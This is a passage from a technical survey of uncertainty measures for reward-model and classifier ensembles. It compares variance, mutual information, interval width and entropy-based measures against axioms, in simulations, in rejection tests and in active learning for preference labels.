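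Among the test pairs, Pair B is Pair A stretched around the same mean, so A3 requires B to be at least as uncertain as A. Pair C is Pair B shifted by 0.25, so A5 requires them to be equally uncertain. But A3 and A5 don't determine how B compares with D. If D is shifted to have the same mean as B, its predictions run from 0.34 to 0.74. That range excludes B's lowest prediction, so D is not a spread-out version of B. B is not a spread-out version of D either, because B has the smaller variance. The conditions therefore allow both the variance ranking, which puts D well above B, and the interval width ranking, which ties them.

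The table shows which of the main measures meet each condition for epistemic uncertainty. All the measures are non-negative, so they all meet A0. "Tied" means that some other distributions score as high as the uniform one.

| Measure | A1: zero if p is known | A2: highest for uniform | A3: rises with spread | A5: unaffected by shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | Yes | Yes, tied | Weak | Yes |
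| Variance of probabilities | Yes | No | Strict | Yes |
| Mutual information (MI) | Yes | No | Strict | No |
| Pairwise divergence, K | Yes | No | Strict | No |
| Entropy interval | Yes | Yes, tied | Weak | No |
| Variance of reward gaps | Yes | No | No | No |

Each entry has a short proof. A1 holds for the two variances, MI and K because each averages squared distances or divergences that are zero only when predictions agree. The width is zero only when a = b. The same is true of the entropy interval, because entropy is not constant on any interval.

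The interval width and the variance of the probabilities satisfy A5, because a shift adds the same constant to every prediction, to their mean and to both ends of the interval. The shift from B to C raises the other four measures, so they violate A5.

For A3, the measures need separate arguments:

- Variance of probabilities: the noise is uncorrelated with the original values, so the new variance is the old one plus Var(Z).
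- MI: H(p̄) stays the same because the mean does. Entropy is strictly concave, so noise around any value lowers the average entropy, and the difference H(p̄) − E[H(p)] grows.
- K: this is MI plus reverse MI, the average of KL(p̄‖p). With p̄ fixed, that divergence is strictly convex in p, so noise raises its average too.
- Width: noise that averages zero can't push a value only inward, so the lowest value can't rise and the highest can't fall. The width may stay the same, however. Moving B's inner predictions from 0.4 and 0.6 out to 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't change it.
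- Entropy interval: a wider interval can only raise the highest entropy and lower the lowest, but if the ends stay put, nothing changes.
- Variance of gaps: suppose eight members predict 0.98 and two predict 0.80. If those two move apart to 0.70 and 0.90, the variance of the gaps falls from 1.004 to 0.989. The move to 0.90 changes the gap more than the move to 0.70 does, and it brings that member closer to the majority.

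Failing A3 and A5 is no reason to reject gap variance for a policy that receives rewards. Wimmer and colleagues wrote the conditions for classifiers, where probabilities are the natural scale, and gap variance behaves well when the gaps themselves are spread or shifted.

The comparison for A2 is between the uniform distribution and an even split, in which p is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Moving from the uniform distribution to the split raises the variance of p from 1/12 to 1/4, MI from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, K from 0.72 bits to infinity, and the variance of the gaps from 3.3 to infinity. The width stays at 1 and the entropy interval at 1 bit. The entropy interval reaches 1 bit even when p can only be between 0 and 1/2.

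### Two conditions that conflict

No measure can meet both A2 and the strict version of A3. Replacing each value p in the uniform distribution by 1 with probability p, and by 0 otherwise, gives an even split between 0 and 1. This is a mean-preserving spread because each replacement averages p. Strict A3 therefore requires the split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, which A2 rules out. A measure that meets A2 and weak A3 must assign the two distributions equal uncertainty, as the width does. Variance and MI fail A2 because they meet strict A3, so this failure is not a further weakness.

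The conflict reflects a disagreement about what epistemic uncertainty is. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the split represents a good deal of knowledge. Someone whose beliefs are split this way knows that people's preferences are unanimous and is unsure only which option they prefer, whereas someone with a uniform distribution knows nothing. MI is higher for the split even though it represents more knowledge, so Wimmer and colleagues consider MI a measure of conflict between hypotheses rather than of ignorance.

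In a paper on measures based on distances between distributions, Sale and colleagues argue instead that if every remaining candidate distribution gives one outcome probability 1, all the uncertainty is epistemic. They say epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when those candidates are equally plausible. They keep the uniform distribution as the maximum only for total uncertainty.

For reward models, the dispute matters little in practice. People disagree about many pairs of responses, so a well-trained ensemble should rarely have half its members certain of one answer and half of the other. The choice between strict and weak A3 matters more, because it determines whether the three inner members of a five-member ensemble affect the measured uncertainty.

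### Corrections to the published results

Wimmer and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that MI violates A3, which contradicts the proof above. In their example, the distribution changes from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. This lowers the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so the change is not a mean-preserving spread and A3 doesn't apply to it. MI also rises in the example, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, so it wouldn't violate A3 even if A3 did apply.

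The distance-based paper repeated the claim in early December 2023. By the end of that month, Sale and colleagues had published a correction in their paper on variance, with a proof that MI meets the weak version. Four of the five people who made the original claim co-wrote the variance paper.

The example for A5 also contains a numerical error. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7] with one on [0.45, 0.85] and give MI values of 0.04 and 0.08. Integrating the entropy gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, an increase of 11%. Because MI does rise, it still violates A5. Their objection to the direction of the change also holds. They argue that if location matters at all, a distribution centered on 1/2 should be the more uncertain one. The effect is larger when predictions come closer to 0 or 1, as in the test pairs, where the shift from B to C raises the highest prediction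 to 0.95.

The main theorem of the paper on variance states that the variance-based measures satisfy strict A3, which covers both total and epistemic uncertainty, but the proof deals only with the epistemic part. The theorem is mistaken about the total, p̄(1 − p̄), which depends only on the mean. A mean-preserving spread leaves it unchanged, so it satisfies only the weak version of A3. The total entropy H(p̄) fails the strict version for the same reason, as Wimmer and colleagues correctly note. Under both decompositions, a mean-preserving spread moves uncertainty from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part without changing the total.

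Variance has an advantage on A4, which concerns aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four members predict 0.35 and one predicts 0.95, so the mean is 0.47. Raising every prediction by 0.02 brings the mean closer to 1/2, but the average entropy of the members falls from 0.805 to 0.799 bits, because the confident member loses more entropy than the other four gain together. Average entropy therefore violates even weak A4. The aleatoric part of the variance split, E[p(1 − p)], equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the predictions. Shifting every prediction equally doesn't change that variance, so the aleatoric part always rises when the shift brings the mean closer to 1/2.

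### Whether the parts add up

The variance split and the entropy split both treat total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Wimmer and colleagues question whether any such sum can be right. Before training, a model has no information about a pair, so its epistemic uncertainty and its total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are on the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero. That would mean people are unanimous about the pair, and the untrained model has no evidence of how much they disagree.

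The interval split gives this result, zero aleatoric uncertainty, for [0, 1], which is harmless only if one reads the aleatoric part as a lower bound. The entropy split avoids the zero by giving complete ignorance a low epistemic score. For the uniform distribution, it divides the total of 1 bit into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The 0.72 bits is an average over all the preference probabilities that might be true, so it does not estimate how much people actually disagree.

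The aleatoric estimate also changes as the model learns, even though the real disagreement between people stays the same. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell along with the epistemic estimate in three of four cases.

Hüllermeier and colleagues raise a related objection to adding an interval's width to entropy. Width describes how imprecisely we know a probability, and entropy describes how random an outcome is, so there is no obvious reason their scales should allow addition. Their supplement examines two combinations that go wrong.

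One measure defines total uncertainty as the highest entropy in the probability interval, and the aleatoric part as that total minus the interval's width. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the interval before any tosses is [0, 1] and the aleatoric part is 0. After nine heads in ten tosses, the interval is [0.75, 0.92] and the aleatoric part is 0.64. With unlimited tosses, the aleatoric part settles at 0.47. It rises and then falls even though the coin never changes, while the total and the width only fall.

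The other combination adds the width to the lowest entropy. Widening the interval from [0.5, 0.6] to [0.5, 0.9] lowers this total from 1.07 to 0.87, even though less is known. The sum min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a) has neither problem in these examples, but Hüllermeier and colleagues also suggest reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately instead of adding them.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show that the entropy split and the variance split are both the law of total variance, with different ways of measuring distance. The spread of outcomes around the overall mean equals the spread of the members around that mean plus the average spread of outcomes around each member. This holds for both the logarithmic and the squared penalty, so adding the two terms needs no further justification. The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" still need to be justified,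 since nothing in the identity refers to learning or to more data.

Several results support that caution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that epistemic uncertainty can't both equal mutual information and be the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof uses a hidden yes-or-no variable that determines the outcome, and training data that reveals nothing about that variable. Mutual information stays at 1 bit however much of this data one collects. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the first criterion but aleatoric by the second, because the training data never reduces it. A single observation of a different kind removes it. A reward model for code might face a similar problem if its annotators never run the programs they compare.

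Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat MI as an estimate of how much the entropy of a prediction will fall with unlimited data, and warn that the estimate can be far off. Under the uniform distribution, MI is 0.28 bits, which is the average reduction over every split to which the model assigns probability. If people turn out to be evenly split, unlimited labels leave the entropy at 1 bit, so the true reduction is 0. If 90% of them agree, it is 0.53 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors when models had seen little data, even with very simple models that were certain to reach the truth eventually.

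More data may not be the only way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues trained neural networks on a two-class problem with known probabilities. Networks with only one or two units in each hidden layer remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 examples. Larger networks removed this excess, which could have been mistaken for noise because more data didn't help. Alamri and colleagues conclude that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without saying whether more data, more computation or a more flexible model would reduce it.

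Researchers still disagree about whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds up against this criticism. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that the popular definitions contradict one another and that a spectrum would describe uncertainty better. According to Alamri and colleagues, Yusuf Sale and three co-authors replied in 2026 that the distinction is sound once one states the modeling setup, and that the failures are due to particular formulas. For preference data, the setup would have to specify at least the annotator pool, what annotators see and the kind of model.

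### Starting from a loss instead of axioms

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose choosing a measure without axioms, based on the decision someone has to make and the loss they suffer if it turns out badly. The person's uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available decision, which is the variance of the label for a squared loss and its entropy for a logarithmic one. Two people who face different decisions may therefore need different measures.

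As with Var(p) and MI, the epistemic part is the expected reduction in loss from learning which member is right. A third loss shows how much depends on the decision. Suppose someone only has to guess which response people prefer, and loses 1 if the next annotator disagrees. The expected loss is min(p, 1 − p) for a known p, so the epistemic part is

min(p̄, 1 − p̄) − E[min(p, 1 − p)].

| Pair | Squared loss (variance) | Logarithmic loss (MI, bits) | Loss of 1 for a wrong guess |
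|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.0200 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.0200 | 0.084 | 0 |
| D | 0.0384 | 0.114 | 0.16 |

Pair C now has no epistemic uncertainty, because all five members favor the first response and learning which member is right would not change the guess. This measure violates A5, strict A3 and the two-way version of A1, but zero is the right value for someone who only has to guess. The measure also falls from 0.10 to 0.006 when the uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7] shifts to [0.45, 0.85], which is the direction Wimmer and colleagues thought natural. Depending on the loss, C can defensibly be called as uncertain as B, more uncertain than B, or not uncertain at all.

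The interval total min(1 − a, b) also fits this scheme if a guess is judged by its worst-case error rate instead of its average. If a coin toss is also allowed, the expected error rate need never exceed 1/2, so the total becomes min(1 − a, b, 1/2). The intervals [0.5, 0.5], [0.3, 0.7] and [0, 1] then all have a total of 1/2. Hüllermeier and colleagues criticized the highest entropy for the same insensitivity. Their axioms rule out this insensitivity because the axioms describe a state of knowledge, not this decision.

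Alamri and colleagues use losses to explain the pattern of passes and failures in Wimmer and colleagues' list. A loss is strictly proper if the only way to minimize it on average is to report the true probability. Every such loss comes with a strictly convex function φ, and the disagreement it assigns to an ensemble is

E[φ(p)] − φ(p̄).

The squared loss φ(p) = p² gives the variance, and the logarithmic loss φ(p) = −H(p) gives MI. Strict convexity of φ alone guarantees strict A3, so every measure built from a strictly convex φ must fail A2.

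A5 is much more selective. Two members at p − h and p + h have a disagreement of about φ″(p)·h²/2 when h is small. For this to be the same at every p, φ″ must be constant, so φ must be quadratic. With two outcomes, the only such measure is the variance of the probabilities, up to a constant factor. Requiring A5 within this family therefore amounts to choosing squared loss, and a measure based on logarithmic loss cannot satisfy it. Alamri and colleagues therefore regard the conditions as constraints on modeling choices rather than universal requirements.

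They also give bounds on how far MI and variance can diverge. If all predictions lie between ε and 1 − ε, then in nats

2·Var(p) ≤ MI ≤ Var(p) / (2ε(1 − ε)).

For predictions between 0.3 and 0.7, MI is 2 to 2.4 times the variance, so violating A5 hardly matters. For predictions between 0.05 and 0.95, MI can be 2 to 10.5 times the variance. The choice between the two measures therefore matters mainly for ensembles with some very confident members.

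Neither list of axioms compares the members' predictions with what people actually prefer. Alamri and colleagues add a term for this, which they call grounding. They draw labels from each member's prediction and calculate the loss that the true probability p* would incur on those labels. With a squared loss, the average over members is

(p̄ − p*)² + Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, and the last two are the epistemic and aleatoric parts. If all five members predict 0.9 when 60% of people prefer the first response, the error term is 0.09, but every epistemic measure in the table is zero, as A1 requires.

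## Controlled tests of the measures on small ensembles

A simulation can provide a correct ranking to compare the measures with, which is a more direct test than checking them against axioms. In one simulation with 40 artificial worlds, interval width tracked epistemic uncertainty slightly better than mutual information (MI) when the ensemble had five members or fewer, while the entropy interval didn't track it at all. The study didn't test variance, but its results for two-member ensembles provide some evidence about it. Other researchers have tested the measures on real data by discarding the most uncertain cases, which is easier to do, but the results are harder to interpret.

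### Two targets that a simulation can compute

Epistemic uncertainty concerns how the model would differ if we trained it on different data of the same kind. A preference dataset is a single draw, usually with one label per pair, so we can't see the true preference probability or the other models we might have trained. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true probability and can draw new labels at will.

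Jeevankumar and colleagues use this to compute two targets. The first is reducible error. Let p* be the true probability and f the prediction of a model trained on a random dataset of a given size. With two outcomes, reducible error is proportional to

E[(f − p*)²] = (E[f] − p*)² + Var(f),

where the averages run over datasets. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible datasets. The second is the variance between training runs.

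The other target is the spread of the predictions, measured as the MI of predictions from many refits of the model. Each refit uses the same training inputs with freshly drawn labels. An ensemble has to estimate this spread from a single dataset.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions doesn't include the bias its models share. The paper's example is a barren granite next to an ore body. If no one drills the granite, every model extrapolates the ore into it, so the spread is close to zero but the reducible error is large.

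Ensembles can also miss part of the variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide it into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the dataset:

Var(f) = E[variance over seeds for a given dataset] + Var(average over seeds for each dataset).

Ensemble members that share a dataset and differ only in their seeds capture the variance due to the seeds but not the variance due to the dataset. Jiménez and colleagues simulated a simple regression problem, trained networks on 20 datasets with ten seeds each, and compared the variance across these networks with that of an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. The ordinary ensemble underestimated the variance, as did ensembles trained on resampled data.

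### Forty simulated worlds

Jeevankumar and colleagues' worlds imitate mineral exploration. Each is a square map with a true probability of finding a deposit at every point. The probabilities come from smooth bumps that represent bodies of rock. Drilling at a point returns "yes" with that point's probability and "no" otherwise. The drill holes cluster around four random spots, much as real ones do.

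The ensemble members are logistic regressions on 128 random features, and they differ only in which resample of the drilling data they were trained on. For each world, the researchers computed the spread target from 80 refits at 784 grid points. They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the target. All the measures used the same ensemble in each world, so none could benefit from better models.

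With two classes, five members and 120 drill holes, width scored 0.519 on average, MI 0.452 and the entropy interval −0.018. Width's lead of 0.067 over MI is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 10⁻⁷).

The entropy interval's failure is expected because the interval nearly vanishes for near-even cases, where the target tends to be highest. Its score rose with more classes, but with twenty it was still only 0.500, far below width's 0.847. Width's lead over MI shrank with more classes and was no longer significant with five. With twenty, MI was slightly ahead.

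### More members help more than a better measure

The next set of runs used two classes and 150 drill holes and varied the number of members.

| Members | Width | MI | Entropy interval | Width's lead over MI | Worlds where width led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.261 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 35 of 40 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.347 | −0.036 | 0.074 | 35 of 40 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.416 | −0.052 | 0.059 | 34 of 40 |
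| 10 | 0.589 | 0.568 | −0.024 | 0.021 | 27 of 40 |
| 20 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.054 | −0.004 | 20 of 40 |
| 40 | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.007 | −0.034 | 12 of 40 |

Width's lead is significant with up to five ensemble members, but not with ten (P = 0.084) or twenty. With forty, MI is significantly ahead (P = 0.010). These leads are calculated from unrounded scores.

Ensemble size matters more than the choice between width and MI. Going from five members to ten raised width's score by 0.11 and MI's by 0.15, and MI with ten members scored well above width with five. How the members differ also matters, since a single network with dropout, run five times and summarized with MI, scored only 0.253.

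Scarcer data did not increase width's lead, although people often recommend credal sets for cases where data are scarce. With five members, the lead stayed between 0.041 and 0.068, with no trend, as the survey shrank from 500 drill holes to 100.

The lead at five members is less certain when other runs are considered, though. The appendices contain two more runs with 150 drill holes. In one the lead was 0.039, and in the other, which used a slightly different model, it was 0.028 and not significant. In a run with 600 holes, there was no lead (−0.009, P = 0.261). For two and three members, the lead was between 0.061 and 0.074 in both runs for which it is reported.

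### What the two-member result says about variance

Variance is not among the measures graded in the main text or the appendices. With two ensemble members, however, variance and width rank the points identically, so variance would have scored the same 0.330 as width, 0.069 above MI.

So width's lead with two members can't come from using the range instead of the variance. Jeevankumar and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that MI is noisy in small ensembles while the range is robust. The approximations for small spreads point to a more specific explanation:

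- MI is about p(1 − p) · SD(gap)² / 2.
- Width is proportional to p(1 − p) · SD(gap) when there are two members.

The target is a mutual information, so it has the first form. But two ensemble members give a very poor estimate of SD(gap), and the mutual information measure uses the square of that estimate.

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at one point and 0.9 at another, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1 at the first and 1.4 at the second. The target is then about 0.125 at the first point and 0.088 at the second. If the two members happen to be too close together at the first point, with a standard deviation of 0.6, MI falls to 0.045 there and the second point wrongly ranks higher. The product for width is 0.15 at the first point and 0.126 at the second, so the order by width is still correct.

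With forty members the estimate of SD(gap) is much more accurate, and MI benefits from having the same form as the target. That would explain the reversal, but it also means the reversal might disappear with a different target. If the researchers had measured the refits' spread as a variance of probabilities, the target would have ranked points by p(1 − p) · SD(gap), which would favor variance and probably width.

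With five members, width and variance no longer have to agree, but this study can't distinguish between them. A large difference is unlikely, because at that size the width limits the standard deviation to a narrow range.

### Neural networks and real rock samples

Jeevankumar and colleagues repeated the comparison using small neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. This check deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because reward models are also neural networks.

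| Members | Width's lead over MI, neural networks | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 0.073 | 0.004 |

Width performs best at every ensemble size, and its lead is largest with forty members. The paper's conclusion that width wins only in small ensembles therefore holds for the logistic models but not for these networks. The explanation based on noisy estimates does not account for this result unless the networks' spread remains a poor guide to the target no matter how many networks there are.

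The researchers also used 1,218 real rock samples from one region of South Australia, with six rock types and measurements of nine chemical elements. They drew 40 surveys of 150 samples each. Width scored higher than MI by 0.032 with two ensemble members and by 0.011 with five, but MI scored higher from ten members on. With forty members, MI scored 0.902 and width scored 0.843.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems because the target was easier to predict. No one can draw fresh labels for real rocks, so the target came from 80 bootstrap refits, the same kind of model that makes up the ensemble. The test shows how well a few members can be used to predict the disagreement among the 80 refits, but not how well they can be used to predict error.

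### From spread to error

All the scores so far are correlations with spread, but people who use a reward model usually care about error. Jeevankumar and colleagues compared spread, this time measured as a variance, with error in a single world with 300 drill holes and found a rank correlation of 0.761. The two differed most at the edges of the densely drilled areas, where the models extrapolate and tend to make the same mistakes.

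Multiplying a measure's correlation with spread by spread's correlation with reducible error gives a rough estimate of the measure's own correlation with reducible error, if the measure's failure to track spread is unrelated to spread's failure to track reducible error. For width, whose correlation with spread is 0.519, the estimate is about 0.4. This is only a guess from one world, since the paper doesn't compare any measure with reducible error directly.

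Applying these results to preference data is a further extrapolation. The simulated probabilities vary smoothly over a two-dimensional map and the models learn from a few hundred labels, while a reward model compares two texts, starts from a pretrained network and learns from tens of thousands of comparisons. The simulated members also learned from different resamples, whereas many reward model ensembles differ only in their seeds. I expect the entropy interval to fail on preference data too, because its failure follows from the shape of the entropy curve. I am much less confident that width would keep its 0.06 lead over MI.

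### Rejecting the most uncertain cases

Most tests on real data don't need a target. They remove the cases with the highest measured uncertainty and check the model's accuracy on the rest. A plot of accuracy against the share removed is called an accuracy-rejection curve, and it should rise if the measure identifies likely mistakes.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, compared Bayesian and credal measures this way. They trained random forests of ten small decision trees on 70% of each standard dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the curves over 100 random splits. For epistemic uncertainty, the generalized Hartley measure, which equals the width when there are two outcomes, seemed to do better than MI. The entropy interval did poorly. For total uncertainty, the Bayesian and credal curves were almost indistinguishable.

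Shaker and Hüllermeier's credal set contains every weighted average of the trees' predictions that their limits on the weights allow, not the whole interval from the lowest prediction to the highest. The trees start with equal weights. Each weight can vary from half to double its starting value, and is multiplied by how well the tree fits the training data. If five members fit equally well, their weights can range from 0.1 to 0.4. Pair B's interval then shrinks from [0.30, 0.70] to [0.42, 0.58], and Pair D's becomes [0.38, 0.58]. D is now wider than B, as it is under variance, because the predictions between the extremes also affect the width. Good results for this width therefore don't quite support using the highest prediction minus the lowest.

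Hüllermeier and colleagues used the same approach in 2022 with forests of 100 trees on nine datasets, again with 100 random splits. They tested eight measures of aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty. Width did well, and the entropy interval was clearly worse. The only other measure that failed was an aleatoric one that subtracts the width from the highest entropy. Both papers present their results as curves, without a table of scores or significance tests, so their results support conclusions only about large differences.

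The aleatoric measures also did well because, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains, the best possible score for rejecting cases is the total expected loss, not the epistemic part. For Pair A, all the members predict about 0.5, so any guess about the next annotator will be wrong about half the time, and removing A raises accuracy. A rejection test therefore favors measures that rank A near the top, but a good epistemic measure should rank it at the bottom.

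They also prove what the best score is when someone wants to limit both the total loss and the regret, the part of the loss due to the model's own error. It is a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) · aleatoric + λ · epistemic,

with λ between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the two parts count equally, which is the ordinary rejection test. Only at λ = 1 does the score depend on epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Six measures on the same predictions

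*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best rejection test for comparing variance, width and MI. It computes three Bayesian and three credal measures from the same predictions, for six kinds of model, each trained ten times. Ordinary ensembles had five members, three more efficient kinds of ensemble had four, and two Bayesian methods made ten predictions each.

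One of the datasets, Camelyon17, consists of microscope images of lymph nodes from cancer patients. Two of the credal measures have identical scores on it, which is consistent with a two-class problem, where both equal the interval width. With two classes, label-wise variance is twice the variance of the probabilities, and the third Bayesian measure is the average distance of the members' predictions from their median. This distance is 0.012 for Pair A, 0.12 for Pairs B and C, and 0.16 for Pair D.

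The table gives the average accuracy over all rejection rates for the ordinary ensembles of five. The models were trained on images from one make of scanner, and the second column shows results on images from two other makes. Net wins are significant wins minus significant losses against the other five measures, summed over all six kinds of model, so the maximum is 30.

| Measure | Same scanner | Other scanners | Net wins, same scanner | Net wins, other scanners |
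|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 0.9756 | 0.9620 | 21 | 30 |
| Width | 0.9754 | 0.9614 | 15 | 12 |
| Variance | 0.9749 | 0.9595 | −5 | −6 |
| MI | 0.9737 | 0.9575 | −18 | −19 |
| Entropy interval | 0.9726 | 0.9558 | −28 | −29 |

The measures rank in the same order in both columns, and those also tested in the simulation rank as they did there, with width ahead of MI and the entropy interval last. The differences are tiny. Width beats MI by 0.2 percentage points on the familiar scanner and 0.4 on the others, and it beats variance by even less.

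Part of this order probably comes from how close the predictions are to 0.5 rather than from how well each measure detects ignorance. Classifiers make most of their mistakes on cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5. For a given spread in the gaps, width and variance raise the scores of these cases more than MI does, while the entropy interval gives them scores near zero. A rejection test would therefore produce the same order even if all the measures captured disagreement equally well.

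Variance did worse than both width and distance from the median, which is odd because it falls between them in how much weight it gives the outermost members. Width depends entirely on those members, and distance from the median gives them relatively little weight. One possible cause is rounding, because the paper's formula computes variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can put very confident predictions in the wrong order. I wouldn't conclude from these results that width is better than a carefully computed variance.

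Wang and colleagues found larger differences when they used the measures to detect images unlike the training data. For ordinary ensembles trained on images of everyday objects and tested on photographs of house numbers, the generalized Hartley measure scored 0.845, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance from the median scored 0.833, the entropy interval 0.795, MI 0.782 and label-wise variance 0.781. But this problem has ten classes, and the entropy interval's better performance here is another sign that such results don't transfer to problems with two. The task is also a questionable test of epistemic uncertainty because, as Paplhám and colleagues point out, the ideal score for it is how common an input is in the new data relative to the old, which doesn't depend on the labels.

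A larger benchmark supports the view that the choice of measure is secondary. Hofman and colleagues ran rejection tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using total uncertainty. A single network was hard to beat, though some Bayesian and some credal methods did. How these methods built the ensemble seemed to matter more than how they represented its uncertainty.

### Using repeated labels as a reference

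Datasets in which many people label the same item allow a more direct test on real data. The share of votes for a label approximates its true probability, so one can estimate the error in the model's prediction. Paplhám and colleagues did this for fourteen uncertainty methods, mostly on images. The methods that best identified large errors were often not the best at detecting unfamiliar images or choosing what to label. Some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. However, the researchers compared whole methods rather than several measures on one ensemble.

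The same test of variance, width and MI would work on preference datasets with several votes per pair, with a correction for noise in the votes. With n votes, the squared difference between the average prediction and the vote share v exceeds the true squared error by p*(1 − p*)/n on average. Subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1) removes this excess on average. With ten votes and p* = 0.5, the excess is 0.025, which is larger than the variance of Pair B. The correction is therefore useless for a single pair, and comparing the measures reliably would take a large number of pairs.

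## Choosing which comparisons to label

Reward models need many labels. Gleave and Irving estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by asking annotators only about the comparisons from which the model should learn most. An obvious method is to choose comparisons on which the members of an ensemble disagree, but the gains have been uneven. They seem to depend less on the measure of disagreement than on how the ensemble members differ, how varied the selected comparisons are and what the labels are for.

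### The labeling loop

Active learning usually starts from a pool of unlabeled pairs and repeats four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on the comparisons labeled so far, starting with a small random set.
2. Compute the uncertainty measure for every pair in the pool, or for a random subset of it.
3. Send the pairs with the highest values to annotators.
4. Add their answers to the training data and return to step 1.

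The standard check is to compare the result with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

If the pool held only the four test pairs and there were money for one label, the choice would depend on the measure.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of probabilities | 0.0002 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0384 | D |
| Interval width | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | B, C or D |
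| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0006 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.114 | D |
| Entropy interval (bits) | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.12 | C |
| Variance of reward gaps | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.69 | C |
| Entropy of the mean (bits) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.995 | A or B |
| Variance of rounded predictions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | A, B or D |

Uncertainty sampling selects the comparisons whose mean prediction has the highest entropy. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so the method can select Pair A, where another label would add almost no information.

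The last measure in the table rounds each member's prediction to 1 or 0. If a share s of the members favor the first response, the variance of the rounded predictions is s(1 − s). This measure can't distinguish A from B or D, because rounding turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1. It is still common in experiments with preferences.

### What one label is worth

Mutual information (MI) is the natural measure for choosing which comparisons to label, because it is the expected information gain from one label. Var(p) is the gain from learning the true p exactly, and a single label provides far less than that.

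How far short is easy to work out. If the annotator prefers the first response, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the members that thought this likely, and the average prediction rises from p̄ to p̄ + Var(p)/p̄. If the annotator prefers the second, the average falls to p̄ − Var(p)/(1 − p̄). The variance of these two outcomes is the amount by which one label is expected to reduce Var(p):

expected reduction = Var(p)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

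This is 0.0016 for B, 0.0021 for C, 0.0059 for D and practically zero for A. MI gives the same order, even though this calculation uses squared error instead of a logarithmic penalty. B and C tie on Var(p), but C ranks higher because its labels are less noisy. So even someone who cares about squared error should rank pairs for labeling roughly by MI.

In a real reward model, a label on one pair also changes the predictions for other pairs, and most of the label's value comes from those changes. The mutual information between the label and the model's parameters includes these effects, but it gives equal weight to all information about the parameters, even though some of it may affect only pairs that nobody will encounter.

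Selecting the highest scores also magnifies the noise of a small ensemble. The top few hundred of 90,000 pairs probably include many for which the five training runs produced widely different predictions by chance.

### Experiments with robots and games

For neural network reward models, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who showed people the pairs of clips on which their three predictors' outputs varied most. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the robot tasks and Atari games, though the results differed a lot from task to task.

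Later papers interpret the rule in two ways. Gleave and Irving use the variance of the members' probabilities. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the variance of rounded predictions. With three members, the rounded version can only be 0 if they all agree or 0.22 if they don't, so it can't rank the pairs they disagree on.

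Shin and colleagues compared this rounded variance with MI, using ensembles of networks that differed only in their random seeds. They selected pairs of recorded movements, had a simulated annotator label them, trained a reward model on the labels and used its rewards to train a policy. They started with five labels in the mazes and added one at a time, and started with 50 for the running robot and added ten at a time.

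The table shows how well the policy performed on the five tasks where a good reward model makes the most difference. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true rewards scores 100.

| Task | Random choice | Rounded variance | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Highway merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
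| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| **Average** | **87.1** | **97.5** | **102.3** |

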